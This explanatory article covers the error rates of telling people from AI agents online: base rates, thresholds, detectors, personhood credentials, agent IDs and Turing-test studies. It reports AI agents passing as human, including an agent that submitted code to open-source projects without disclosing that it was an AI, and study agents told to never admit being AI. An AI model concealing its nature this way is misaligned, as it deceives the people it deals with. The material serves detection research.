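# The error rates of telling humans from AI agents online

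## The two errors and how they are counted

Chat users, social platforms, websites and survey companies have to tell people from AI agents online every day, mostly with no way to check whether they were right. An AI agent is software driven by a language model that converses, posts or operates websites with little or no human steering. Bot is a broader term for any automated account or visitor, including a simple script that uses no AI. Anyone who judges whether the other party is a person can make two kinds of error. A missed agent, or false negative, is an AI agent taken for a person. A false alarm, or false positive, is a person taken for an AI agent or a bot.

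In August 2026, a story about a missed agent, an AI mistaken for a human, spread on TikTok. *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?* (Miraflor, 2026) describes a woman who thought she was chatting with a friend on the app, then learned that an AI had been answering in the friend's place. The story is based on one user's video.

People also mistake humans for AI. For two years, callers have asked Jessica Lindsey, who answers phones for the outsourcing company Concentrix, whether she is an AI or shouted at her to put a representative on the line. They have usually just struggled through an automated menu, and when she starts reading from a script that American Express approved, they think they have reached another machine. Bloomberg reported her story, and Slashdot excerpted it in *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*.

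### From cases to rates

To learn how often a judge errs, a researcher takes a set of parties whose true nature the researcher already knows, has the judge or test sort them, and counts. Every agent ends up flagged or missed, and every person ends up flagged or passed. Four rates come out of those counts:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{agents flagged}}{\text{all agents}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{people flagged}}{\text{all people}}$$

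$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{all agents}}{\text{all parties}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{agents flagged}}{\text{agents flagged} + \text{people flagged}}$$

The catch rate (also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of agents that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of humans that it flags. The base rate is the share of all tested accounts that are agents. Precision depends on all three rates. It is the probability that a flagged account really is an agent, which is what a moderator reviewing that account needs to know.

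Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. *Unsupervised Social Bot Detection via Structural Information Theory* (2024) relies on it because its dataset holds roughly as many malicious accounts as benign ones. Few real populations are that balanced, and when one group is much larger than the other, even a useless test can have very high accuracy.

### Why the base rate matters so much

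Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 visits, AI agents make 1% of them, and the site runs a test that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. The test flags 9,500 of the 10,000 agent visits and 19,800 of the 990,000 human visits. About two-thirds of the 29,300 flagged visits are therefore human, and the test's precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 32%.

Now let agents make 30% of the visits and leave the test alone. It flags 285,000 agents and 14,000 people, and precision is 95%.

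In general, with base rate $b$, catch rate $c$ and false-alarm rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,c}{b\,c + (1-b)\,f}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a visitor is an agent by $c/f$, which is 47.5 for this test. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a flag raises them to only about 1 to 2. If they start at 3 to 7, it raises them to about 20 to 1. Psychologists have long known that people overlook the starting odds. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper on datasets that researchers assemble with detectors, traces the point to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on the base-rate fallacy.

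As the base rate of agents rises, a flag becomes more trustworthy but a pass becomes less so, even though the test hasn't changed. At a base rate of 1%, about one in 1,900 passed visits comes from an agent. At 30%, about one in 47 does.

None of this is visible in the test's accuracy. At the 1% base rate, the test gets just under 98% of visits right, while a test that flagged nobody would get 99% right. The flagged share is also misleading, since the site flags 2.9% of its visits, nearly three times the true share of agents. If both error rates are known, the true share can be calculated from the flagged share, as in the survey research discussed later.

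The base rate on the web is hard to determine. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, attributes 57.5% of webpage requests to bots, and that the French security group Thales attributes 53% of traffic to them. Both figures cover all bots, including the crawlers that collect training data, so neither gives the share of AI agents. They also come from detection systems that recognise traffic when it identifies itself or matches a known signature, so they tend to miss agents that imitate human browsing well.

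### Moving the threshold

Most software tests give each visitor a score and flag as agents those who score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer people but lets more agents through, and lowering it does the reverse. The table applies three thresholds to the example above, in which agents make 1% of 1,000,000 visits. It assumes that the scores of agents and people follow two bell curves of equal width, a textbook model that is only roughly true of real detectors.

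| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Agents missed | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73% | 0.1% | 2,700 | 990 | 88% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Low | 99% | 8.5% | 100 | 84,150 | 11% |

Every row uses the same detector. Raising the threshold from the middle setting to the high one prevents 18,810 false alarms on human visits but lets in 2,200 more agents. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does, which the later section on people mistaken for machines discusses. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020), a guide to detecting bots in Twitter conversations about COVID-19, recommends a threshold with high precision when false positives are unacceptable and one with high recall when false negatives are. One of its models, which classified accounts by their text, raised so many false alarms that the researchers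 set its threshold at 0.7, which cut its false-positive rate by a third.

A threshold also determines how many accounts a researcher counts as bots. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) criticized research that used Botometer, a tool that scored Twitter accounts for how bot-like they looked. They argued that researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold, and those who expect few will choose a high one. Choosing the best threshold requires knowing the share of bots, which is what the study is trying to measure. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) reject the suggestion that researchers in their field adjust thresholds to suit themselves, and say that the critics offer no evidence of it. They build such detectors themselves, so they have a stake in the matter. But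 the circularity remains even when researchers are honest, because anyone who keeps the tool's default threshold relies on an assumption about the share of bots that comes from its makers' data.

Because a single detector can produce any row of the table, comparing two detectors takes a measure that ignores where each one draws the line. One is d-prime:

$$d' = z(c) - z(f)$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The test in the example has $z(0.95) = 1.64$ and $z(0.02) = -2.05$, so its d-prime is 3.7, as it is for every row of the table. A d-prime of zero means the judgments are no better than guessing. The measure is most useful for human judges, because they vary widely in how suspicious they are. Someone who catches 90% of agents while accusing 80% of people has a d-prime of about 0.4. Someone who catches 60% of agents but accuses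 only 10% of people is a much better judge, with a d-prime of about 1.5.

The other common measure is AUC, the "area under the curve". The ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the chance that the classifier gives a random AI agent a more machine-like score than a random person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the bell-curve model, the example test has an AUC of about 0.996, yet two in three of its flags are wrong when agents make 1% of visits. *Prevalence Determines Precision* notes, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), that ROC summaries don't change with the base rate. AUC is therefore a fair way to compare detectors on the same data, but a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a particular website.

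A catch rate alone doesn't show how accurate a test is, because a test that flags everybody catches 100% of agents. A low catch rate is also hard to interpret. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots served as judges and identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. The judges may have been unable to tell the difference, or they may have called nearly everybody human, and only their verdicts on real people would show which. Relative figures also leave out necessary information. Meta told the *Financial Times* that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Those claims concern forbidden content rather than bots, but without starting rates or a split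 between the two kinds of error, nobody can work out from them how many innocent posts are removed.

### Conversations, accounts, visits and survey responses

People and software make these judgements about four different things, and each comes with its own evidence.

When the judge is a conversation partner, it is usually a person who has only a few minutes of talk to go on. In many experiments, the judge chats with one person and one AI and must say which is the human. This forced choice makes the base rate 50%, and every missed agent also produces a false alarm. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a judge in a *PNAS* study who mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human with 87% confidence. When instructed to adopt a particular personality, GPT-4.5 was judged the human in 73% of such contests. Judges therefore chose correctly 27% of the time,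 which corresponds to an AUC of 0.27, well below chance. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reports that another model won 56%. In ordinary chats, users have no second conversation for comparison and usually haven't been warned to be on guard.

The evidence for judging an account is its history of posts over months, their timing, and who follows whom. The platform can also demand more evidence. In October 2026, X added a "liveness check" to test whether people run the profiles it suspects (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*).

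When a visitor arrives at a website, software decides whether it is a human or a program, often within a second or so, from the browser's technical traits and the way the visitor moves and clicks. These checks include CAPTCHAs, tests meant to admit people and stop programs, which may show a puzzle or run in the background.

A researcher checking a survey response has the finished questionnaire, perhaps with timings and a few typed answers, and often can't go back to whoever filled it in.

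An error rate from one of these settings doesn't carry over to another, because nearly everything that produced it is different. How well a judge spots stilted conversation doesn't predict how well a website can detect bots from mouse movements. Even within a setting, the rates don't carry over well. Cresci and colleagues give the example of a detector that looks for accounts retweeting in synchrony, which would probably be useless against bots that exist to follow people in bulk. Bots in one network tend to share quirks because one operator made them all, so a detector trained on those quirks can do very well on that network but poorly on another operator's. Nor can we assume that detectors that did well on the scripted bots of 2015 will catch the same share of accounts run by a language model.

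False-alarm rates likewise depend on which people the researcher tests. Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil inflated Botometer's false-alarm rate by testing it on members of the US Congress and Nobel laureates, whose accounts are atypical. The objection is fair for estimating the average user's rate. But if Botometer does mistake members of Congress for bots more often, their higher rate is real, and an average over all users would hide it.

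The unit being counted also matters. One crawler can make thousands of webpage requests, so a share of requests can differ greatly from a share of visitors. Similarly, if the false-alarm rate is 2% per visit and errors are independent, someone who makes 50 visits has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the errors probably cluster, so that a person with an unusual browser sets off the test repeatedly while most people never do.

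### When the truth itself is mixed

All of these rates assume that each party is either a person or an agent. Many parties online are a mix of the two, and a study has to define which category they belong to before it can measure a test's error rates on them.

When a person has a chatbot write a post, reads it over and publishes it, a detector that flags the text as AI-written is correct. If the platform then treats the account as a bot, that is a false alarm, because a person approved the words and chose to post them. The same flag would count as correct in a study of texts and as a false alarm in a study of authors.

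Shopping agents raise a similar difficulty. When someone sends an agent to buy shoes, the visitor is software but the customer is human. Flagging that visit is correct if the site owner wants to know what is operating the browser, but a mistake if the owner only wants to keep out machines with no customer behind them. The same difficulty arises with phone calls. Kim (2026), in *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다* ("Something that is not a person phoned our company"), reports a South Korean recruiter's post on a forum for office workers about a call from a job applicant's AI assistant, which identified itself as an AI and asked about moving an interview. The recruiter was right about what was calling, but there was a real applicant behind the call, and the recruiter now thought less of that person.

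On 17 October 2026 Meta's automated systems suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first pointed to accounts that post, share or comment very frequently, according to Legum's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026). A day later it said that a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate, in bursts that "resembled automated bot traffic", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Meta apologised and called the suspension a mistake. If Meta's second explanation is right, the event counts as a correct detection when errors are counted by visit but as a false alarm when they are counted by account, because the traffic was automated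 but the account belonged to a real organisation.

An agent can also disclose that it is an AI in one place and not in another. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI agent named "Kai Gritun" that got its code accepted into well-known open-source projects without disclosing that it wasn't human. But it introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent when it emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Any maintainer who accepted the code believing that a person wrote it missed an agent, while Lawson had nothing to detect because the agent had told him.

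Accounts that a person and a program run together, which researchers call cyborgs, distort the statistics most. Software does much of the posting, and a human steps in when needed. Cresci and colleagues point out that labelling these accounts as human because somebody answers when asked makes a detector's false-alarm rate look higher than it is. In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 800 people, 100 bots and 100 cyborgs, and flags 16 of the people, 95 of the bots and 80 of the cyborgs. With the same accounts flagged, counting the cyborgs as people gives a false-alarm rate of 10.7% and a catch rate of 95%, while counting them as bots gives a false-alarm rate of 2% and a catch rate of 87.5%.

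Cresci and colleagues propose having several annotators label accounts by a published set of rules, and replacing the yes-or-no label with a score for how automated each account is. This would make studies easier to compare, but a platform that must either suspend an account or leave it up would still need a cut-off score.

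## Four positions on what to do

Platforms can try to detect AI agents, give people a way to prove they are human, require machines to identify themselves, or control what visitors do, whether they are human or not. A platform that sets a cut-off score has already chosen to rely on detection. Many advocates combine two of these approaches, and several sell what they recommend.

### Detect better

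The case for detection is that an AI agent can write like a person but still use a browser differently. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with student volunteers on a website built for the purpose. The students moved the mouse pointer across the page in continuous curves, while the agents' pointers appeared directly at the spot to be clicked. Some agents also scrolled to a button in one instant jump, probably because they got its location from the page's underlying code. Others scrolled in short bursts, as software would if it had to take a new screenshot after each move.

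An agent's connection to the website leaves traces too. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that agents from Google and Anthropic set up their connections in almost the same way but used the mouse and keyboard differently. A developer who disguises one kind of trace may therefore still leave another. Their classifier, which combined both kinds, made no errors in the researchers' own tests.

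Cloudflare's Elmore and Wolters argue in *Introducing Precursor* that some traces are hard to fake because they come from the human body. A hand pivots at the wrist, so the pointer tends to travel in arcs. The hand also trembles slightly, and people take a moment to click a checkbox after seeing it. Adding random noise to a bot's movements doesn't reproduce these constraints. A bot may still get through a single check, so Precursor, which Cloudflare launched in July 2026, monitors the whole session. On this view, a detector only has to make a convincing imitation cost more than the visit is worth.

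Survey companies make a similar argument. CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research* advises researchers to look at how participants answer instead of what they answer, since agents pass the usual attention checks about as often as people do. In the company's own trial, its software caught every agent and wrongly flagged under 1% of people. CAPTCHA designers are still developing puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) calls current defences "merely speed bumps" for agents that can reason, and proposes 27 new families of puzzle. These use tasks that people solve by intuition but that agents plan at excessive length, a difference the designers call a cognitive gap.

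Detection also works on agents whose operators refuse to cooperate. Wang and colleagues note that several well-known agents, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, don't use the main system for signing their requests. Websites have to recognise those agents from their traces.

The advocates acknowledge that current detectors may not keep working. Wang and colleagues say that the agents they tested don't try to evade detection by default, and they expect an arms race as developers make agents more human-like. CloudResearch says there is no permanent solution, and has one team build agents to defeat another team's detectors. The advocates are therefore claiming that defenders can keep up, which a single excellent test result can't establish.

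### Let people prove they are human

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, expect defenders to fall behind. Older filters worked because bots couldn't read distorted letters or use a browser normally, and these weaknesses disappear as AI improves. The group predicted that websites would at first recognise agents by their unusual behaviour, but that agents might in time learn to imitate people.

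They would therefore base the test on AI's inability to appear in person or forge secure cryptography. An issuer checks someone offline once and gives them a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person. The holder can show it to websites without revealing who they are. Tobin South, a co-author, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the US office that issues driving licences. The cryptographic limit might not last, because it depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard for people and AI alike, and the paper says only that nobody knew an efficient way to solve them.

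Their other main argument is that as AI makes fake accounts cheaper, an attacker can make up for a good detector by creating more. If a detector removes 95% of fake accounts, someone who creates 10,000 keeps 500, and someone who creates 200,000 keeps 10,000. If a site instead allows one account per credential, and each issuer gives a person only one credential, the attacker's total depends on how many credentials they can buy, borrow or steal.

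Credentials could also help where there is no AI-written text to find. Adler and colleagues describe large numbers of false accounts that create fake popularity by only reposting what real people have written. They also worry that institutions overwhelmed by deception may fall back on demanding everyone's legal identity, and they present credentials as a way to avoid that.

World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, has built such a system around iris-scanning devices. World's *Private Proof of Human* (2026) stresses uniqueness because, if a system confirms only that some person is present, an agent's operator could hire a "human farm" whose staff pass the check for machines all day. World rejects face unlock on phones as proof for this reason. It also rejects government IDs, which it considers ineffective and a surveillance risk.

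Other supporters disagree about who should issue the proof. According to Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity, believes that private companies can't supply the public foundation and that states should endorse people's digital identities. The article also criticizes World for promising individuals control while appearing to want to run everything itself. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, so that nobody depends on one.

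World has also had trouble persuading ordinary users to enrol, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). This is a problem for the argument as well as the company, because as long as few people hold a credential, most visitors without one are still people, and a site that turns them away will raise many false alarms. World has kept adding uses, most recently in banking (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

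### Make machines identify themselves

Governments and websites could put the burden on whoever runs an AI agent, instead of asking billions of people to prove they are human. Legislators have begun to do this. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act deals with telling people that they are interacting with an AI system.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, argue that such a notice isn't enough, because someone who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one, whether it has passed any safety tests, or whom to contact when it malfunctions. The paper proposes giving each running instance of a system, such as one user's chat session, an ID linked to information about its properties and past incidents. It compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find that aircraft's maintenance history. *Visibility into AI Agents*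 (2024) similarly says that a unique identifier can connect a harmful action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Proposed Group* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, describes a proposed group that would work on declarations for agents, on the grounds that older identity systems suit only people and static machines.

An accurate ID also resolves some of the mixed cases that are hard for detectors to classify. If a shopping agent discloses what it is and whom it works for, the shop knows that the visitor is a machine acting for a customer.

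Chan and colleagues would mainly use rewards to encourage operators to take part. Websites could let agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, and payment services could slow down, but not block, transactions without an ID. They cite HTTPS, the system that certifies websites, as a precedent. It became normal without a central enforcer because browsers, search engines and others pushed for it. Some large operators already find identification worthwhile. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon's AWS among those that cryptographically sign requests from their platforms, and says that reliable access can be worth the loss of anonymity.

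But an agent can also lose access by identifying itself. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and sent their seven agents to the site. The controls fully blocked only Manus, an agent from Meta, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think the controls recognised it because it had identified itself. An operator who saw that result would have a good reason to stop identifying its agents.

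A missing ID doesn't reveal much either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) concedes that a service dealing only with agents could require IDs, but that this would be harder for a service that also deals with other visitors. A visitor without an ID might be a fraudster's agent or an ordinary person. One way to narrow this down is to combine IDs with credentials. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, World's AgentKit lets a verified person delegate their proof of humanity to an agent, so the agent can show that a real person is behind it.

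### Judge conduct instead

Cloudflare's essay argues that a site's owner needs to know whether a visitor is attacking the site, using more capacity than the visit is worth, or faking views of advertisements, rather than whether the visitor is human. It says that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." For example, a site may welcome a search engine's crawler but want to get rid of a person committing fraud. The essay also argues that there is no meaningful difference between a person booking concert tickets and an AI assistant booking the same tickets for them.

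If a site applies the same rules to everyone, failing to detect a well-behaved agent does no damage. But the site can still wrongly punish harmless behaviour, or punish one visitor for what another did. Meta's suspension of the No Kings account was an error of the first kind, if the company's later explanation is right. A speed limit would have slowed the software without silencing the organisation.

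The simplest such rule is a rate limit. A server counts the requests from each source over a short period, and delays or refuses any above a set number. Deciding what counts as one source is hard. Most websites don't require visitors to log in, so servers often count by IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. An office or a privacy service may put many people behind one address. Cloudflare gives the example of a server that allows 10 requests per second from each client but 100 from an address it believes is shared. A server that misses the sharing blocks people who have done nothing unusual, while one that wrongly assumes sharing gives a single abuser ten times the usual allowance. Someone who controls 100 ordinary addresses can also send 1,000 requests per second without exceeding the limit at any of them.

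Cloudflare calls the underlying problem a trilemma, because web access can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. The web today is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back as somebody new. Requiring a login makes visitors accountable but ends their anonymity. Cloudflare would like to avoid this choice by using anonymous tokens. Since 2019 it has accepted tokens from a system called Privacy Pass, which show that a visitor has passed an earlier check without revealing which one of the visitors it was. These tokens are poorly suited to rate limiting, because if someone receives 100 and misbehaves after using a few, nobody can cancel the rest. Newer designs would let visitors prove that they have a good history with a site without revealing who they are.

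Cloudflare itself warns that a system that uses those tokens to prove good behaviour can also prove that a visitor owns an approved device or has an Apple or Google account, and that websites might start to require such proof. People with old phones or unusual software would then lose access, however well they behaved.

Another approach is to check visitors only when they could do real damage. Elmore and Wolters say that Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, runs nearly 3 billion times a day at points such as login, signup and checkout, and becomes more demanding when a visit looks risky. This spares people who are only reading. But Turnstile still tests whether the visitor is genuine, so it is detection applied at fewer points. A check that ignores whether the visitor is a human or an agent would ask the cardholder to approve the purchase on their phone. The cardholder's own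 shopping agent would pass, because the cardholder would approve. A thief with only the card number would fail, and so would the thief's agent.

Sites can also set different rules for different actions. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes visits in which a person browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an assistant. No single label is right for the whole visit, but the shop can still decide who may read pages, reserve stock or open accounts. It also helps to watch conduct throughout a visit because, as Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* points out, criminals can hijack an agent after a site has come to trust it.

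Cloudflare plans several alternatives to blocking every bot. Useful agents would wait in a queue. Suspected bots would be blocked, challenged or let through at random, so that their developers couldn't learn how they were detected. Others would get decoy pages, some with false prices or stock levels. The effects on a person mistaken for a bot would differ greatly. Waiting in a queue would take a little time, but a person shown a false price might never find out that anything had gone wrong.

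The last two examples also show that Cloudflare still tries to tell bots from people. Its essay says the ability to detect automation "remains critical", and it launched Precursor less than three months later. It uses detection as one input to its rules about conduct.

### When good conduct isn't enough

Rules about conduct work badly when the harm comes from who is taking part. Sales with a per-person limit are a mild case. World sold 500 hats to shopping agents, limited to one per verified human, and Unchained reports that "Creating extra agents did not create extra eligibility." The shop could accept orders from people or programs, but it had to know how many people were behind them. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars will likewise reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for verified humans, World says. Voting needs a stricter limit, because one person casting a thousand ballots is committing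 fraud even if they follow every rule about conduct.

Surveys are harder to protect because an agent can answer every question politely, consistently and at a human pace, and the response is still useless to a researcher who wants to know what a person thinks. CloudResearch warns that even a small share of such responses can invalidate a study. A rate limit might stop one operator from filling in thousands of questionnaires, but it won't stop a participant from letting an agent fill in one.

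On a dating site, even a charming and well-behaved agent is a problem, because users are there to meet humans. World says dating is one of the services that should put humans first, and Axios lists Tinder among World's partners. Nouran Soliman, another co-author of the credentials paper, told MIT News that people who want to deal only with verified humans online have no reasonable way to do so.

Public debate is a more mixed case. A good argument is no worse for coming from a machine, but readers also treat the number of people who support a view as evidence, and agents can fake that number. If 10,000 accounts each repost two messages a day, none comes near a sensible rate limit. A platform could ban coordinated posting, but to enforce the ban it would have to show that the accounts were coordinated. Cloudflare's essay is mostly about crawling, overload and fraud, where bad conduct is easier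 to see, so its case is much stronger for an online shop than for an election forum.

### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much anonymity people should give up, but much of it depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

- Can people tell? If users could reliably recognise an agent in conversation, a duty to disclose would add little, and platforms could lean on users' reports. Adler and colleagues think many people already struggle to.
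- Can software tell, and will it go on being able to? Wang and colleagues and Adler and colleagues both expect agents to behave more like people. They differ over whether defenders will find new traces as the old ones fade. The most useful evidence would be catch rates against agents that are trying to hide, measured repeatedly at the same false-alarm rate.
- Which error does more harm? A survey company may accept losing some honest participants to keep agents out. A shop that turns away customers, or a platform that suspends a campaign group during a protest, has more reason to tolerate agents and restrict only what they do.
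- Do credentials, labels and signatures err less than detection? People can lend or sell a credential, and an operator can leave off a label or misuse a signature, so agents will get past all three. People without a credential may find themselves treated as machines. A fair comparison would count both errors for each scheme, including the people who never enrolled and the agents that never declared themselves.

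## Can people tell an AI agent from a person?

In short text chats with strangers, people do about as well as chance at telling a person from a language model if the model has been told how to act human. They have done better with speech and with models without such instructions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments lasting five to fifteen minutes.

### The Turing test

The best-known experiments use a format that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge chats with a person and a machine, which both try to convince the judge that they are human, and then has to choose which one is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported the experiments behind the 73% figure for GPT-4.5 mentioned earlier, which used five-minute chats. The journal version, *Large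 language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a replication with fifteen-minute chats.

The participants in the five-minute experiments were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge saw two conversations side by side, then said which one they thought was with a human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Participants also took turns as the human in other people's games, and got no feedback after a round. The median game had eight messages.

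The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that judges were making an effort. The researchers told all the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them recent news and details of the game. In some games, the researchers also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so the results for it reflect what an operator who prepares carefully can achieve more than how a chatbot comes across by default.

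| AI system | Length of chat | Judges who took the AI for the human | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | −0.3 |
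| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | −0.2 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 1.4 |

Since every missed agent in this format is also a false alarm, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate always add up to 100%, and a judge can't be generally trusting or generally suspicious. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, the two rates were 27% and 73%. The d-prime values in the table follow from the share of correct choices, $p$:

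$$d' = \frac{z(p) - z(1-p)}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,z(p)$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the extra information a judge has when comparing two parties instead of seeing only one. For GPT-4.5 with its persona, $z(0.27)$ is −0.61 and d-prime is about −0.9.

A clearly negative d-prime means that judges noticed a difference between the two parties but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each party with their expectations of how people and machines behave, and a model can match the expectations for a person better than a real stranger does. They add that the human participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

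The persona made a large difference. Without it, judges did better than chance overall against both models, and GPT-4.5 did not significantly outperform ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are not as good at working out how to do so. The rate of missed agents therefore depends heavily on the operator. A company whose chatbot merely doesn't say that it is an AI will probably fool fewer people than a fraudster who has tested several personas, although Jones says such a prompt is relatively easy to write.

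The rate also depends on who is judging. LLaMa with its persona fooled 65% of the Prolific judges but only 45% of the students. The students were judging fellow students, and could ask about campus slang or places to eat lunch. Even with this shared background, they took GPT-4.5 for the human 69% of the time.

For the fifteen-minute version, the researchers recruited 205 people from Prolific and made every game run its full length. The conversations had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59%, which is barely distinguishable statistically from chance. In the shorter games, 76% of Prolific judges had taken GPT-4.5 for the human. The two results come from different people and different chat lengths, so they don't establish that GPT-5 is worse at passing for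 human, but they are a reason not to assume that each new model will fool more people than the last. The models now in use are newer than any in the table, so it doesn't show their rates.

Judges did better against older language models, identifying them more than 90% of the time in earlier three-party tests that Jones and Bergen cite. In 2023 the company AI21 Labs ran a large online game in which players talked to one party and guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They correctly identified 60% of the bots and 73% of the people, which gives a false-alarm rate of 27% and a d-prime of about 0.9.

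In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond conversation. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges assessed the output of people and AI systems on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. The range of tasks helps show how well AI imitates people in general, but a caption or a single associated word gives a judge much less evidence than a conversation does.

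### When nobody has mentioned AI

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary chats, in which users are seldom on guard. The researchers put 786 people from Prolific into groups of three, and each group spent ten minutes in a text chat ranking survival equipment, debating a self-driving car's moral dilemma or inventing a film plot. Some groups were all human, while others included one or two AI agents. Every group member had a neutral name such as Kevin or Bob. The researchers told participants they would be working with other participants and said nothing about AI.

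The agents had no special training, only written instructions to use casual language, hesitate, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being AI. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted something half the time, which kept the agents from answering at machine speed or dominating the discussion.

Afterwards, each participant judged both teammates:

| | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
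|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human teammates | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

Participants caught 31.7% of the AI teammates and called 27.6% of the human ones AI. To calculate d-prime, Yan and colleagues added a half to each count and one to each total, a standard correction that keeps the formula usable when a rate is 0% or 100%:

$$c = \frac{217.5}{686} = 0.317 \qquad f = \frac{245.5}{888} = 0.276$$

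$$d' = z(0.317) - z(0.276) = -0.476 - (-0.593) = 0.117$$

The 95% confidence interval for d-prime runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have had no ability to tell AI teammates from human ones. These rates count "not sure" as not calling the teammate an AI. Leaving those answers out raises the catch rate to 37.7% and the false-alarm rate to 33.1%, but d-prime stays at 0.12.

An accusation from one of these participants carried almost no information. They called 462 teammates AI and were right about 217 of them, a precision of 47%, when 44% of all the teammates they judged were AI. An accusation multiplied the odds that a teammate was AI by only 1.15. On a platform where 1% of accounts were AI agents, a report from a user with this level of skill would raise the probability that an account was an agent from 1% to about 1.15%, so a platform that relied on such reports would mostly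 investigate people.

The participants rated AI teammates as slightly less human than human teammates, with averages of 5.1 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The difference is statistically reliable, but it was far too small to help them tell whether any one teammate was an AI. The type of task made no reliable difference to how well they recognised the agents. Half of the agents were supportive and half were argumentative, and participants noticed the contrast, but this made no reliable difference to recognition either.

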